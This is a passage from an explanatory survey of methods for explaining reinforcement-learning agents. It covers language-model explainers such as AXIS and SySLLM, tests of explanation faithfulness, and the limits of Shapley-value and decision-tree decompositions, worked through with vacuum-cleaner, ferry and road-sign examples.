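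In the second example, the level in the first tank briefly moves away from its target before moving towards it. A user asks why the agent doesn't prevent this by applying the opposite control for 200 seconds. According to the paper's main text, the simulation showed an immediate improvement in the first tank but a worse problem in the second. The printed answer states that opposite control amplifies the problem and destabilises both tanks, without mentioning the improvement in the first.

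### Questioning a simulator

AXIS, a system by Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, lets a language model run several simulations before it answers. It explains the actions of one agent among several, such as a self-driving car in traffic. The model can use four commands:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
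| what | Looks up what a vehicle was doing at a given time |
| whatif | Makes a vehicle do something else from a given time |
| remove | Runs the scene without a particular vehicle |
| add | Runs the scene with an additional vehicle |

The model first receives the user's question and a text description of the scene. It issues a command, the simulator runs it, and a program puts the result into words. The model then writes a provisional explanation. These steps repeat for up to ten rounds or until the model decides it has enough information. It then writes the final answer.

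The method draws on a theory of how people choose causes. If a drunk driver hits a tree, people usually blame the alcohol. In similar situations, a sober driver would not have crashed, whereas a drunk one might have crashed even without the tree. The language model can change the scene to look for causes that make this kind of difference.

In one scenario from the paper, vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0 and slows down to turn right, and vehicle 0 moves to the left lane. In a run without vehicle 1, vehicle 0 stays in its lane. In another run, vehicle 0 is forced to stay behind vehicle 1, which makes the drive less safe and less efficient. Both results support the explanation that vehicle 0 changed lanes because of vehicle 1. The example also includes the conclusion that vehicle 2 had no influence, but the only evidence for this is a "what" command, which returned that vehicle 2 was yielding.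 Establishing this would have required running the scene without vehicle 2.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios. Five had normal driving, two had a driver who behaved irrationally, and three had vehicles hidden from view. Another language model, Claude 3.5, compared each explanation with an expert's and scored its correctness from 1 to 5. It also used the explanations to predict the car's goal and next action. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the language model without a simulator and the second is for AXIS.

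| Model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models and goal prediction improved for four, but next-action prediction worsened for three. With no explanation, Claude predicted the goal 56 per cent of the time and the next action 53 per cent, so several of the explanations helped little or not at all.

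The comparison also favours AXIS. The researchers scored the explanations from every round and used the one with the best combination of correctness and preference, whereas the language model alone had no rounds to choose from. A real user would have no expert answer for picking the best round. The standard errors are large, at about 0.3 for correctness and 10 percentage points for the predictions, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance.

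AXIS did worst when the cause was unusual. Its simulator runs only the tests that the language model chooses. In the scenes with irrational drivers, the models seemed to treat every driver as sensible, so they never tested what would happen if a vehicle behaved irrationally. In the scenes with hidden vehicles, they either missed the hidden vehicle's influence or treated every other vehicle as hidden.

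A reader can trace statements about what happened in an altered scene to a particular simulation run, provided the simulator is accurate. For example, DeepSeek-V3's explanation included the statement that vehicle 0 had to slow down when it stayed in its lane. o4-mini's explanation described the lane change as "deliberate". The simulations supported the claimed effect on speed, but the claim about intention came from the language model.

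### Summarising a whole policy

Admoni and colleagues use a language model to describe an agent's general behaviour instead of a single action. Their system, SySLLM, works as follows:

1. A rule-based program describes each observation and action in words, for example that there is a locked door ahead and the agent moves forward.
2. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, reads these descriptions and the rewards from many episodes and writes a summary of the agent's behaviour.
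3. If there is too much text for the model to read at once, the program divides it up. The model summarises each part and then summarises the summaries.
4. The model writes several candidate summaries, and the program selects one.

To select a summary, the program converts each candidate into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It averages these lists and ranks the candidates by their distance from the average. Candidates close to the average tend to be general and those further away more specific, so the program chooses one from the middle of the ranking. The researchers call this a consensus, but the program does not merge the candidates or check them against the episodes, so a false claim that most candidates share would probably appear in the chosen summary.

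Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched two-minute videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. On average, SySLLM's summaries covered 84 per cent of the students' points, and the students accepted 84 per cent of SySLLM's points. Partial matches counted as half. All the experts who assessed one agent rejected the claim that it frequently checked for walls in its path and on adjacent tiles.

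In a study with 192 participants, 75.5 per cent preferred the text to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a version of the video summaries described earlier. The text did not make participants significantly more accurate at matching a summary to one of three agents, but it did make them significantly more confident for an agent that could see only nearby squares.

A program can check some claims in these summaries, such as that one agent opens the red door before the blue one, or that another avoids lava, by counting how often this happens. But the language model added its own interpretation, that avoiding lava demonstrates "awareness of environmental hazards". It also described an agent that chose its actions at random as "predictable". This may mean only that the agent consistently did badly, but a reader could easily conclude that it followed a pattern. Experts gave this summary the highest precision score,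 93 per cent, so their agreement with a summary is weak evidence about how an agent makes decisions.

Participants also read more into the text than it could support. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) quotes one participant who wrote that the summary explained why the agent turned at seemingly random corners, and another who believed it had revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using", such as always turning right at a wall. The agent was a trained network with no such line of code. The language model had seen only descriptions of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reason in the summary was inferred from behaviour.

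Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, acknowledges that the more abstract and fluent a summary is, the harder it is to judge whether the summary is faithful. One idea from the first version of the work is to show each claimed pattern alongside clips of the agent. A reader could then check, for example, whether the agent turns right at walls, but the clips would not show whether it follows a rule for doing so.

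## Testing whether the explanation is faithful

Suppose the owner of the robot vacuum cleaner reads that it docked "because its battery was empty". If this is false, the error could have entered at any of three steps:

- *Decomposition* turns the agent into components. It fails if the surrogate tree tests the battery level but the cleaner's network responded to fading daylight.
- *Selection* picks the reasons that answer the question. It fails if the cleaner docked because its battery was low and the program passes on only that the dock was close.
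- *Wording* turns the reasons into text. It fails if a language model turns "battery at 18 per cent" into "battery empty".

The finished sentence does not show which step failed, so it helps to test the steps separately. The comparison between causal search and language models for behaviour trees came close to testing selection alone, because the language models had all the information they needed and still often gave the wrong reason. Love and colleagues think the models could not reliably link causes to effects, especially those far apart in time.

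If someone knows how often each step fails, they can calculate a minimum for the whole process:

share of explanations without any error ≥ 1 − (e₁ + e₂ + e₃)

Here e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the failure rates of decomposition, selection and wording. Suppose decomposition and wording each fail in at most 10 per cent of cases and selection never fails. Then at least 80 out of 100 explanations have neither the wrong components nor faulty wording, however the two errors overlap. If both rates are exactly 10 per cent, the number ranges from 80, when the errors affect different explanations, to 90, when they affect the same ones. It is about 81 if the errors are independent (0.9 × 0.9).

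The rates have to be measured in the kinds of situations people ask about. If people ask about only one state in ten, a surrogate that disagrees with the agent in 10 per cent of all states could be wrong in all of those states. This is plausible because people tend to ask when an agent does something odd, and a surrogate may not have learned odd behaviour well. Fidelity also can't replace the success rate of decomposition, because a surrogate can match every action and still misrepresent the reasons for it.

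### Same actions, different reasons

Cleaner A docks when its battery is at 20 per cent or less. Cleaner B docks once 80 minutes have passed since it left the dock, whatever its battery level. Both always start fully charged and use one percentage point of battery per minute. The last row of the table shows a state that never occurs in their logs.

| Minutes since leaving the dock | Battery | Cleaner A | Cleaner B |
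|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | Carries on | Carries on |
| 79 | 21% | Carries on | Carries on |
| 80 | 20% | Docks | Docks |
| 82 | 18% | Docks | Docks |
| 40, after starting half charged | 10% | Docks | Carries on |

A decision tree that tests only the battery level has a fidelity of 100 per cent for both cleaners, but it correctly explains only A's decisions. Recording another thousand ordinary runs would not reveal the difference. DAgger, the training loop that lets the tree act in the agent's place, would not reveal it either, because the tree would act exactly as B does and never reach a state where they disagree. Someone has to create such a state, for example by cutting the power to the dock overnight so that the cleaner leaves with half a charge.

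If an owner who wants longer cleaning runs reads that B docks because of its battery, they might buy a bigger one, but B would still come back after 80 minutes.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests rely on the assumption that models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently although they make the same decisions. For the cleaners' logs, a method that correctly gave the battery as A's reason and the clock as B's would therefore count as unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg leave it to later work to determine whether the assumption is valid.

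The ambiguous states in the search-and-rescue task are similar. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) show an engineer moving east, as it would under either strategy. The strategies differ at the next step, so an observer only has to wait to tell them apart, whereas waiting would not help with the vacuum cleaners.

### Changing a cited reason

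A more direct test is to change the condition that the explanation gives as the reason and see whether the agent still takes the same action. At minute 82, someone could make B's battery sensor read 60 per cent and leave its clock alone. B would still dock, so the battery was not its reason. If they instead set the clock back to 30 minutes and left the battery at 18 per cent, B would carry on cleaning.

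Changing one condition at a time can miss reasons that are each enough to cause an action. Suppose cleaner C docks if its battery is low *or* 80 minutes have passed. At minute 82 both conditions hold, so C docks even if either is changed alone, and a tester could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two measures that together address this problem. *Comprehensiveness* is how much the output changes when someone removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest. *Sufficiency* is how well those inputs alone preserve the output. If an explanation cites only C's low battery, that input alone is enough to preserve the docking, but removing it does not change the action, so the explanation left out another sufficient reason.

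The altered state also has to be one that the agent could plausibly encounter. A cleaner that starts fully charged never has 60 per cent of its battery left after 82 minutes. A simple rule such as B's can handle this combination, but a neural network might react to how unusual the input is. Starting the cleaner half charged takes longer than faking a sensor reading, but it produces a state that could occur.

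Some kinds of explanation are easy to test. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024), researchers asked three language models to explain their own answers in two text-classification tasks. When the models quoted the words that had supposedly mattered, their choices often matched what people would have picked, but did not always describe the decision accurately. The models also rewrote the text so that their answer should change, and the researchers could test these counterfactuals by feeding the new text back in. The counterfactuals could be highly faithful, but each one needed checking. Similarly, if the vacuum cleaner says "I would have carried on if my battery had been at 60 per cent", its owner can test that.

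### Predicting the agent from its explanation

A reader can use a written explanation to predict what the agent will do, although the explanation can't choose actions itself as a surrogate can. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) turns this into a test for language models. A person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then either infers how the model would answer a different question or decides that the explanation does not help. A *precise* explanation leads to inferences that match the model's real answers, and a *generalisable* one also shows how the model handles questions other than the original.

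In *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that says sparrows can fly because all birds can fly, then says that penguins can't. The first answer is correct, but the model can't be following the rule it gave as an explanation. Chen and colleagues train models on artificial examples with consistent explanations to reduce such contradictions.

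A good prediction may owe nothing to the explanation, so researchers need a baseline. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses two phases:

without the explanation: ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)
with the explanation: ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

A person or program first predicts the model's answer to a new input after seeing the original input and the model's answer to it, then predicts again after also seeing the explanation. If the first predictions are right 80 per cent of the time and the second 83 per cent, the explanation added three percentage points. Without the first phase, the explanation would get credit for the full 83 per cent. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the two phases to people as well as language-model judges.

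The predictor must also be unable to copy the answer from the explanation. "It will dock in two minutes" is an excellent forecast but gives no reason for docking. Yang and colleagues hid the agent's decision from their explaining model partly to prevent this shortcut.

Even with these precautions, prediction has the same weakness as fidelity. "It docks when its battery is low" lets an owner predict B's behaviour perfectly as long as B starts fully charged. A true explanation can also fail the test if it covers too little. In the search-and-rescue experiments, GPT-4 often recognised that an agent was following a fixed route but could not predict its next move.

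Jacovi and Goldberg are even more sceptical of tests that measure how well people work with the help of explanations. They imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words whenever a model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

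### Comparing what influenced the decision and the explanation

When a language model explains its own answer, researchers can calculate which words of the question influenced the answer and which influenced the explanation. If the two sets differ, the explanation probably draws on something other than what produced the answer. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for over 85,000 multiple-choice answers and 428,000 explanations by two small Llama models.

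Each word gets one attribution for the answer and one for the explanation. The researchers rank the words by each set of attributions and calculate the Spearman correlation between the rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [ m (m² − 1) ]

Here m is the number of words and dᵢ is the difference between word i's two ranks. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose a language model controls the vacuum cleaner and its decision depends most on the battery, then the dust, clock and door. If its explanation depends most on the clock, then the dust, battery and door, the differences are 2, 0, 2 and 0. Their squares add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/60 = 0.2.

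The results depended heavily on how the researchers calculated the attributions. One method, LIME, repeatedly hides random words and fits a simple model to the effects. The other, layer integrated gradients, adds up how sensitive the output is to each word as the input changes from a blank baseline to the real text. The last column shows results for the larger model on a set of common-sense questions, with five explanations per answer.

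| Attribution method | Mean correlation across models and datasets | Worst, mean and best of five explanations |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.05, 0.18, 0.32 |
| Layer integrated gradients | 0.39 to 0.46 | 0.34, 0.42, 0.49 |

The correlations were about the same for right and wrong answers, so a correct answer does not mean that its explanation reflects what influenced the answer. Plausibility is not evidence of this either, since three annotators gave a sample of the explanations an average plausibility score of 2.92 out of 3 despite the low correlations.

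Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to prefer the explanation with the highest correlation over the one with the lowest. For the larger model on the common-sense questions, this raised the mean correlation under LIME by 13 per cent, though the absolute increase was small, from 0.18 to 0.21. Training only on the best explanations lowered it to 0.11. The improvements carried over to new datasets, but mostly not to other attribution methods.

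The two methods also differed on which explanations were good. They ranked the same explanation first in about 20 per cent of cases, and their top three overlapped by about 60 per cent. Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but two random rankings of five explanations would have the same first choice 20 per cent of the time and share 60 per cent of their top three on average. If the reported overlap is the share of explanations in common, both results are what chance would produce. The test can therefore show a general mismatch between answers and explanations, but it is a poor basis for trusting one explanation over another.

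Even a high correlation would not establish faithfulness. Admoni acknowledges that many supposed measures of faithfulness actually measure *self-consistency*, which is whether the same inputs influence the decision and the explanation. The explanation can still be false about those inputs. For example, a robot cleaner that docks because of its battery level and then writes "the battery level made no difference" probably used the battery reading in both the decision and the explanation.

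Attributions can also fail to distinguish cleaner A from cleaner B. Suppose someone calculates Shapley values as Qian and colleagues do, by averaging over states that match the known inputs, and takes those states from the log. At minute 82, the battery level and the time can each be inferred from the other. Knowing either one raises the probability of docking from, say, an average of 0.10 to 1, and adding the other changes nothing. Each therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.45, whether the cleaner is A or B.

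### Model checking as a reference

Most of these tests lack a reliable correct answer for comparison. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, get one from a model checker, a program that examines every reachable state of a formally described environment. The description has to list the states, the possible actions and the probability of each outcome. The checker then calculates three quantities for each state s:

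- V(s) is the highest probability of reaching the goal that any policy can achieve from s.
- Q(s, a) is that probability if the agent takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards.
- D(s) is the lowest achievable probability of ending up in an unsafe state.

For example, suppose the vacuum cleaner can reach its dock through the hall, which works 90 per cent of the time, or through the back corridor, which works 70 per cent. Then Q is 0.9 for the hall and 0.7 for the corridor, and V is 0.9. These values are exact for the described environment, so nobody has to judge whether an answer sounds right.

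The researchers put ten types of query to language models:

| About | Query | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| One state | How likely is success from here? | V(s) |
| One state | Is this a bottleneck, a state that every successful run passes through? | Yes, if the goal becomes unreachable without it |
| Actions in one state | Which action is best? | The one with the highest Q |
| Actions in one state | Which action is worst? | The one with the lowest Q |
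| Actions in one state | How do all the actions rank? | Their order by Q |
| A group of states | Is there a bottleneck among them? | Yes, if at least one state is a bottleneck |
| A group of states | Is there a dead end among them? | Yes, if V(s) = 0 for at least one state |
| Two states | Which is more promising? | The one with the higher V |
| Two states | Which is safer? | The one with the lower D |
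| Two states | Which is the bottleneck? | The one that every successful run passes through |

The evaluation covered three openly available models and a program that answered at random. Each type of query had at most 20 test cases, chosen to favour difficult ones, such as two states with nearly equal chances of success. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Environment | Task | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 1B | Random |
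|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Cross slippery ice without falling into a hole | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Wolf-Goat-Cabbage | Ferry all three across a river safely | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Water Jug | Measure out a volume in a limited number of moves | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Transporter | Collect and deliver an item | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Stock Market | Reach a target value without going bankrupt | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
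| Job Shop | Finish all jobs by a deadline | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Dam | Keep the water level safe and meet demand | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| **Average** | | **0.85** | **0.70** | **0.43** | **0.51** |

Qwen3.5, which reasons step by step, did best overall but barely beat random answers in Job Shop. Gemma 3 1B scored below random answers on these cases and about the same as them on randomly chosen ones (0.55 versus 0.54). The hardest queries were finding a dead end in a group of states (0.59 on average), naming the worst action (0.60) and finding a bottleneck in a group (0.63). Gemma 3 1B scored exactly 0.50 on dead ends in all seven environments. Half the groups contained a dead end, so always giving the same answer would also get this score.

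The reference answers are exact, but the scores are less precise than they look. The random program scored exactly 0 or 1 on some comparisons between two states. That would be extremely unlikely over 20 questions, so these scores probably come from very few cases. The paper also says an estimated probability is correct only if it equals V(s), yet random guesses scored 0.45 to 0.75 on this query, which suggests that the scoring gave partial credit for close estimates.

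### Is passing necessary for a faithful explanation?

The queries test what a language model knows about optimal behaviour, and agents often don't behave optimally. Gross and Spieker acknowledge this but argue that a model must still pass the queries to explain a policy faithfully. In their view, any explanation of a policy consists of claims about the environment, such as that an action is poor or a state is unsafe. A model that gets these claims wrong could not faithfully explain any policy in that environment.

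This argument seems too strong. Suppose a language model receives cleaner B's program and writes, "It docked because 80 minutes had passed." The explanation is faithful even if the model can't tell whether docking was the best action or how likely the cleaner was to get stuck. Explanations based on a behaviour tree or a decision path are often like this, because they list the conditions the agent tested without evaluating its choice.

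Knowledge of the environment matters more when an explanation mentions consequences, as in "It docked because it would otherwise have run flat." A language model that misjudges the danger could easily get this wrong. But a faithful explanation has to report the danger the *agent* expected, which may differ from the real one. If the cleaner's value estimates greatly exaggerate the risk, the explanation should give the exaggerated figure. The language model could read that figure off a reward decomposition without being able to calculate the true risk.

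Passing is also not sufficient. A model that answers all ten types of query perfectly could still tell B's owner that the battery was the reason, because docking with a low battery is sensible. It might even be more likely to say this, just as GPT-4 tended to assume that a search-and-rescue agent would do the sensible thing.

Gross and Spieker point out that a model checker can also analyse one fixed policy. It could calculate how likely this cleaner is to reach its dock, which is closer to what an explanation needs. But A and B do the same thing in every state they reach from a full charge, so the checker would calculate the same probabilities for both. It could distinguish them only if its description of the environment included starting half charged.

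The test is best seen as a check on one part of explaining behaviour, which is predicting what an action will lead to. If a language model has to make that prediction itself, a score near random is a good reason not to trust its explanations. The researchers also hope the scores indicate how far to trust language models in environments too complex for a model checker. They have not tested this, and the large differences between their seven environments are a reason for caution.

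### Explaining or remembering

Qwen3.5 did best on Wolf-Goat-Cabbage and Water Jug, classic puzzles that probably appeared many times in its training data. Its high scores could come partly from memory, although these puzzles may also be easier because they don't involve chance. In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) looked for the influence of memory by disguising a familiar environment.

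The researchers trained agents to cross Frozen Lake and to land a simulated spacecraft in Lunar Lander, then collected 47 failures from the first task and 44 from the second. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 explained each failure from a record of what happened. For the disguised version of Lunar Lander, the researchers removed the name and reversed the state representation.

With the disguise, explanations by GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct, while those by DeepSeek-R1 became more correct. The other ratings, such as helpfulness and coherence, mostly stayed the same or improved, even for the two models whose explanations contained more mistakes. The researchers suggest that these two models had relied on prior knowledge of Lunar Lander, whereas DeepSeek-R1 had relied more on the record.

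The evidence for this is fairly weak. The differences were modest, the disguise may not have hidden the environment completely, and GPT-5 graded all the explanations, including its own, though one of the researchers reviewed its grades and found them mostly reliable. Relying on memory is not always a fault. A model can infer from the name "Lunar Lander" that gravity pulls the craft down and that it must land gently, which helps in working out why it crashed.

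GPT-5 graded correctness partly by comparing each explanation with one written by a person. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human answers to measure faithfulness, because those answers reflect what people think the model should have done. Here, the person and the language model could both explain that the craft had tilted too far, but neither could tell from the record why the agent's network had fired the wrong engine.

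### How much faithfulness is enough?

Researchers disagree about whether an account that only approximates the agent's decision-making counts as an explanation. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that an explanation should represent some part of the mechanism that produced the output. When a user asks a language model why it gave an answer, the model runs again and produces more text, and nothing guarantees that this text describes the earlier run. On this view, calling the text an explanation is misleading, even if it sounds sensible.

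The argument is a persuasive reason not to assume that an explanation is faithful without testing it. It doesn't show that such explanations are always wrong, because the same network produces both the answer and the explanation and may use the same information for both. The argument also applies less directly when the language model puts into words components that another program has extracted from the agent. Faithfulness then depends on whether those components represent the agent's mechanism.

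Jacovi and Goldberg agree that faithfulness concerns the actual reasoning process, but they prefer to judge it by degree than by a yes-or-no standard. A determined critic will always find an input on which an explanation departs from the model, and these counterexamples do not help anyone choose between methods.

Zhang and colleagues hold that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, which depends on its purpose and audience. Jacovi and Goldberg also want methods that are faithful enough to be useful in practice, but they don't accept a user's success as evidence of faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, rely mainly on whether an explanation captures the agent's strategy and helps people predict its actions.

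The two vacuum cleaners suggest a way to settle part of this disagreement. "It docks when its battery is low" is good enough for an owner of cleaner B who only wants to know when to expect it back, but not for one who is about to buy a bigger battery. The explanation has to keep predicting behaviour correctly after the changes its user is likely to make, and a developer can test this by making those changes. For cleaner B, the predictions are reliable only when a run starts with the original battery fully charged, and a careful developer would state this limit. Even within this limit, the explanation is useful but not faithful, because B's decision to dock never depends on its battery level.

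Some users need to know the actual process even if they don't plan to change anything. Jacovi and Goldberg mention a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. Suppose one program relies on previous convictions and another on the defendant's address, and the two have agreed on every defendant so far. An explanation that cited convictions would predict both programs' outputs equally well, but a defendant labelled dangerous by the second program because of their address would have good reason to object.

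## What an explanation by parts leaves out

A faithful explanation can still omit much of what produced an action. Whether it counts as complete depends on which of three meanings the word has:

- An explanation is *additively* complete if the contributions of its parts add up to the total that it divides.
- It is *causally* complete if it covers everything that produced the behaviour.
- It is *predictively* complete if a listener can use it to work out what the agent would do in new cases.

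Shapley values are always additively complete, which means they sum to the difference between the model's output given every feature and its output given none. Game theorists call this property efficiency. It can make an explanation look more thorough than it is, because the values add up even when the list of features omits the real cause. Cleaner B, for example, docks 80 minutes after it sets out, whatever its battery level. If someone leaves the time off the list, the battery gets the whole difference of 0.90 between the average probability of docking and certainty.

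### Both conditions or either one

An explanation can also name every cause without letting a listener predict what the agent will do. Suppose a ferry stops when its speed is high *and* an obstacle is near, while a tug stops when *either* condition holds.

| Conditions present | Ferry | Tug |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Carries on | Carries on |
| Obstacle near | Carries on | Stops |
| Speed high | Carries on | Stops |
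| Both | Stops | Stops |

One afternoon both conditions hold and both vessels stop. The Shapley value calculation counts stopping as 1 and carrying on as 0, starts from "neither", and adds the conditions one at a time in each order.

| Vessel | Order | Obstacle adds | Speed adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | Obstacle first | 0 | 1 |
| Ferry | Speed first | 1 | 0 |
| Tug | Obstacle first | 1 | 0 |
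| Tug | Speed first | 0 | 1 |

Each condition's average contribution is 0.5 for both the ferry and the tug. A template would therefore produce the same sentence for both: "The vessel stopped because an obstacle was near and its speed was high, and the two mattered equally." The sentence lists every cause, and the contributions add up to 1. But if the captain slows down and the obstacle stays where it is, only the ferry will set off again.

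The two vessels get the same values because Shapley values divide each joint effect equally among the features involved, a result from 1963 that *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) restates. The ferry has a single joint effect of 1, so each condition gets half. In the tug, each condition has an effect of 1 by itself, and the joint effect is −1 because the second condition adds nothing to the first. Each condition's value is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes more generally that individual Shapley values cannot show whether features reinforce or duplicate one another.

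A program can recover the difference by reporting the joint effect separately:

joint effect = v(both) − v(obstacle only) − v(speed only) + v(neither)

This is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the ferry and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the tug. In this simple case, a template could turn the positive number into "both were necessary" and the negative one into "either would have been enough". With more features, the list soon becomes too long to read, since ten features have 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

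### Several correct decompositions

Even with joint effects included, there is more than one way to divide up the tug's decision to stop.

| Method | Obstacle | Speed | Joint effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | None | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| A single "or" effect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley interaction index keeps the ordinary Shapley values and adds joint effects to them. As *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out, the parts then no longer add up to the total, because the individual values already account for all of it. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) restores the sum by changing the individual values. The last row follows *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023), which calculates "and" effects and "or" effects separately. An "or" effect disappears only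 when all its conditions do, so one number can describe the tug.

Decision trees have the same problem. A programmer could write the ferry's rule in two ways:

```
Tree 1                          Tree 2
Is an obstacle near?            Is the speed high?
    No: carry on                    No: carry on
    Yes: is the speed high?         Yes: is an obstacle near?
        No: carry on                    No: carry on
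        Yes: stop                       Yes: stop
```

The trees agree in every state. But if the ferry is moving slowly in open water and a passenger asks why it hasn't stopped, the path through tree 1 gives "because there was no obstacle", and the path through tree 2 gives "because the speed was low". Saulières sorts surrogates into decision trees, graphs, programs, rules and equations, and the same policy could often be written in several of these forms.

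One reason to prefer a decomposition is that the agent actually runs it. If the ferry's software is tree 1, it never reads the speed sensor in open water, so a broken sensor would make no difference there. Under tree 2, a broken sensor might cause an error. An engineer can test this by disconnecting the sensor. A neural network may not check the conditions in any order, in which case neither tree has this advantage.

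Another possible reason is that Shapley values are the only division that satisfies a particular set of axioms, including efficiency and equal credit for features with identical effects. However, other axioms lead to other divisions, so one still has to choose the axioms. The equal-credit axiom is why the ferry and the tug get the same explanation, even though it sounds fair for partners sharing a profit.

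The intended use of an explanation can also decide which decomposition to choose. A captain who wants to get moving again needs to know whether removing one condition is enough, which favours a decomposition that includes joint effects. Usefulness is a good reason to choose one accurate description over another, but it is not evidence that the agent's software contains the chosen parts.

### Which quantity to divide

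Before dividing credit among features, someone has to decide what the credit is for. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish three quantities for an agent trained by reinforcement learning:

- *Action choice* is the probability that the agent takes a particular action.
- *Value estimate* is the total reward that the agent, or an observer, predicts from the current state.
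- *Performance* is the total reward that the agent can actually expect to collect.

Each needs its own definition of v(C), the result when only the features in C are known. For action choice, it is the average that Qian and colleagues used. For value estimates, the predicted total reward V(s′) takes the place of the policy's probabilities:

v(C) = Σ Pr(s′ | s_C) V(s′), summed over states s′

For performance, the agent has to act on its partial knowledge. Whenever it is in the state in question, it picks its action with the probabilities calculated for action choice. Everywhere else it follows its normal policy, and v(C) is its expected total reward.

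*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) compares the three using the example of a car that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction shows a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second shows a left arrow and a distance of 2 miles. The car loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 for reaching the destination. Either turn at the first junction leads to the destination, and the routes are equally long, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map and ends the journey.

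| Quantity | First junction: arrow, distance | Second junction: arrow, distance |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Performance | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Value estimate | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The sign at the first junction influences which way the car turns, but the car earns 8 points either way, so the sign contributes nothing to performance. At the second junction, a car that turned at random would average 4 points instead of 9, and the arrow and the distance together account for the 5-point difference. The value estimates depend on how each junction compares with the average of 8.5. The sign at the first junction shows that the car is still far away, which lowers the estimate from 8.5 to 8.

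An explanation that does not identify the quantity it divides can therefore mislead. For example, "The sign had no effect" is true of the car's performance at the first junction but false of its choice. Beechey and colleagues criticise earlier studies for applying Shapley values to value estimates without working out what the results meant. Their clearest example is noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent. Every game ends in a draw if the agent plays well, so its value estimate is always zero and every square gets a Shapley value of zero. In a position where the agent had to block a line or lose, dividing performance instead gave the most credit to the opponent's two marks in that line.

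One feature can also influence an agent's choice of action more than another does without contributing more to its performance. In a small grid world, knowing the agent's x-coordinate raised the probability of the best move more than knowing its y-coordinate did. Yet the two contributed equally to performance, because knowing the x-coordinate also made the worst move more likely.

The researchers describe the car as following the arrows and ignoring the distances, but the distance still gets half the credit for each turn because an observer can infer either reading from the other, as with cleaner B's battery and clock. Calculating the joint effect would not help. It comes to 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, which suggests that either reading would be enough. Either is enough for an observer predicting the car's turn, but the car itself needs the arrow.

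Filling in the unknown arrow without regard to its link with the distance would instead give the arrow 0.5 and the distance 0. This result matches what the car uses, but Beechey and colleagues prefer to avoid this method because it involves signs that never occur, such as a left arrow with 10 miles. Both methods are defensible, and the user needs to know which one the explanation relies on.

The researchers warn that Shapley values do not reveal an agent's internal reasoning, and that people can easily read too much into them. For example, their 2023 paper gives a plausible explanation of why one of a simulated taxi's coordinates mattered more than the other. In the 2025 paper, they report that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates, and that their explanation had considered only some of the possible combinations of features.

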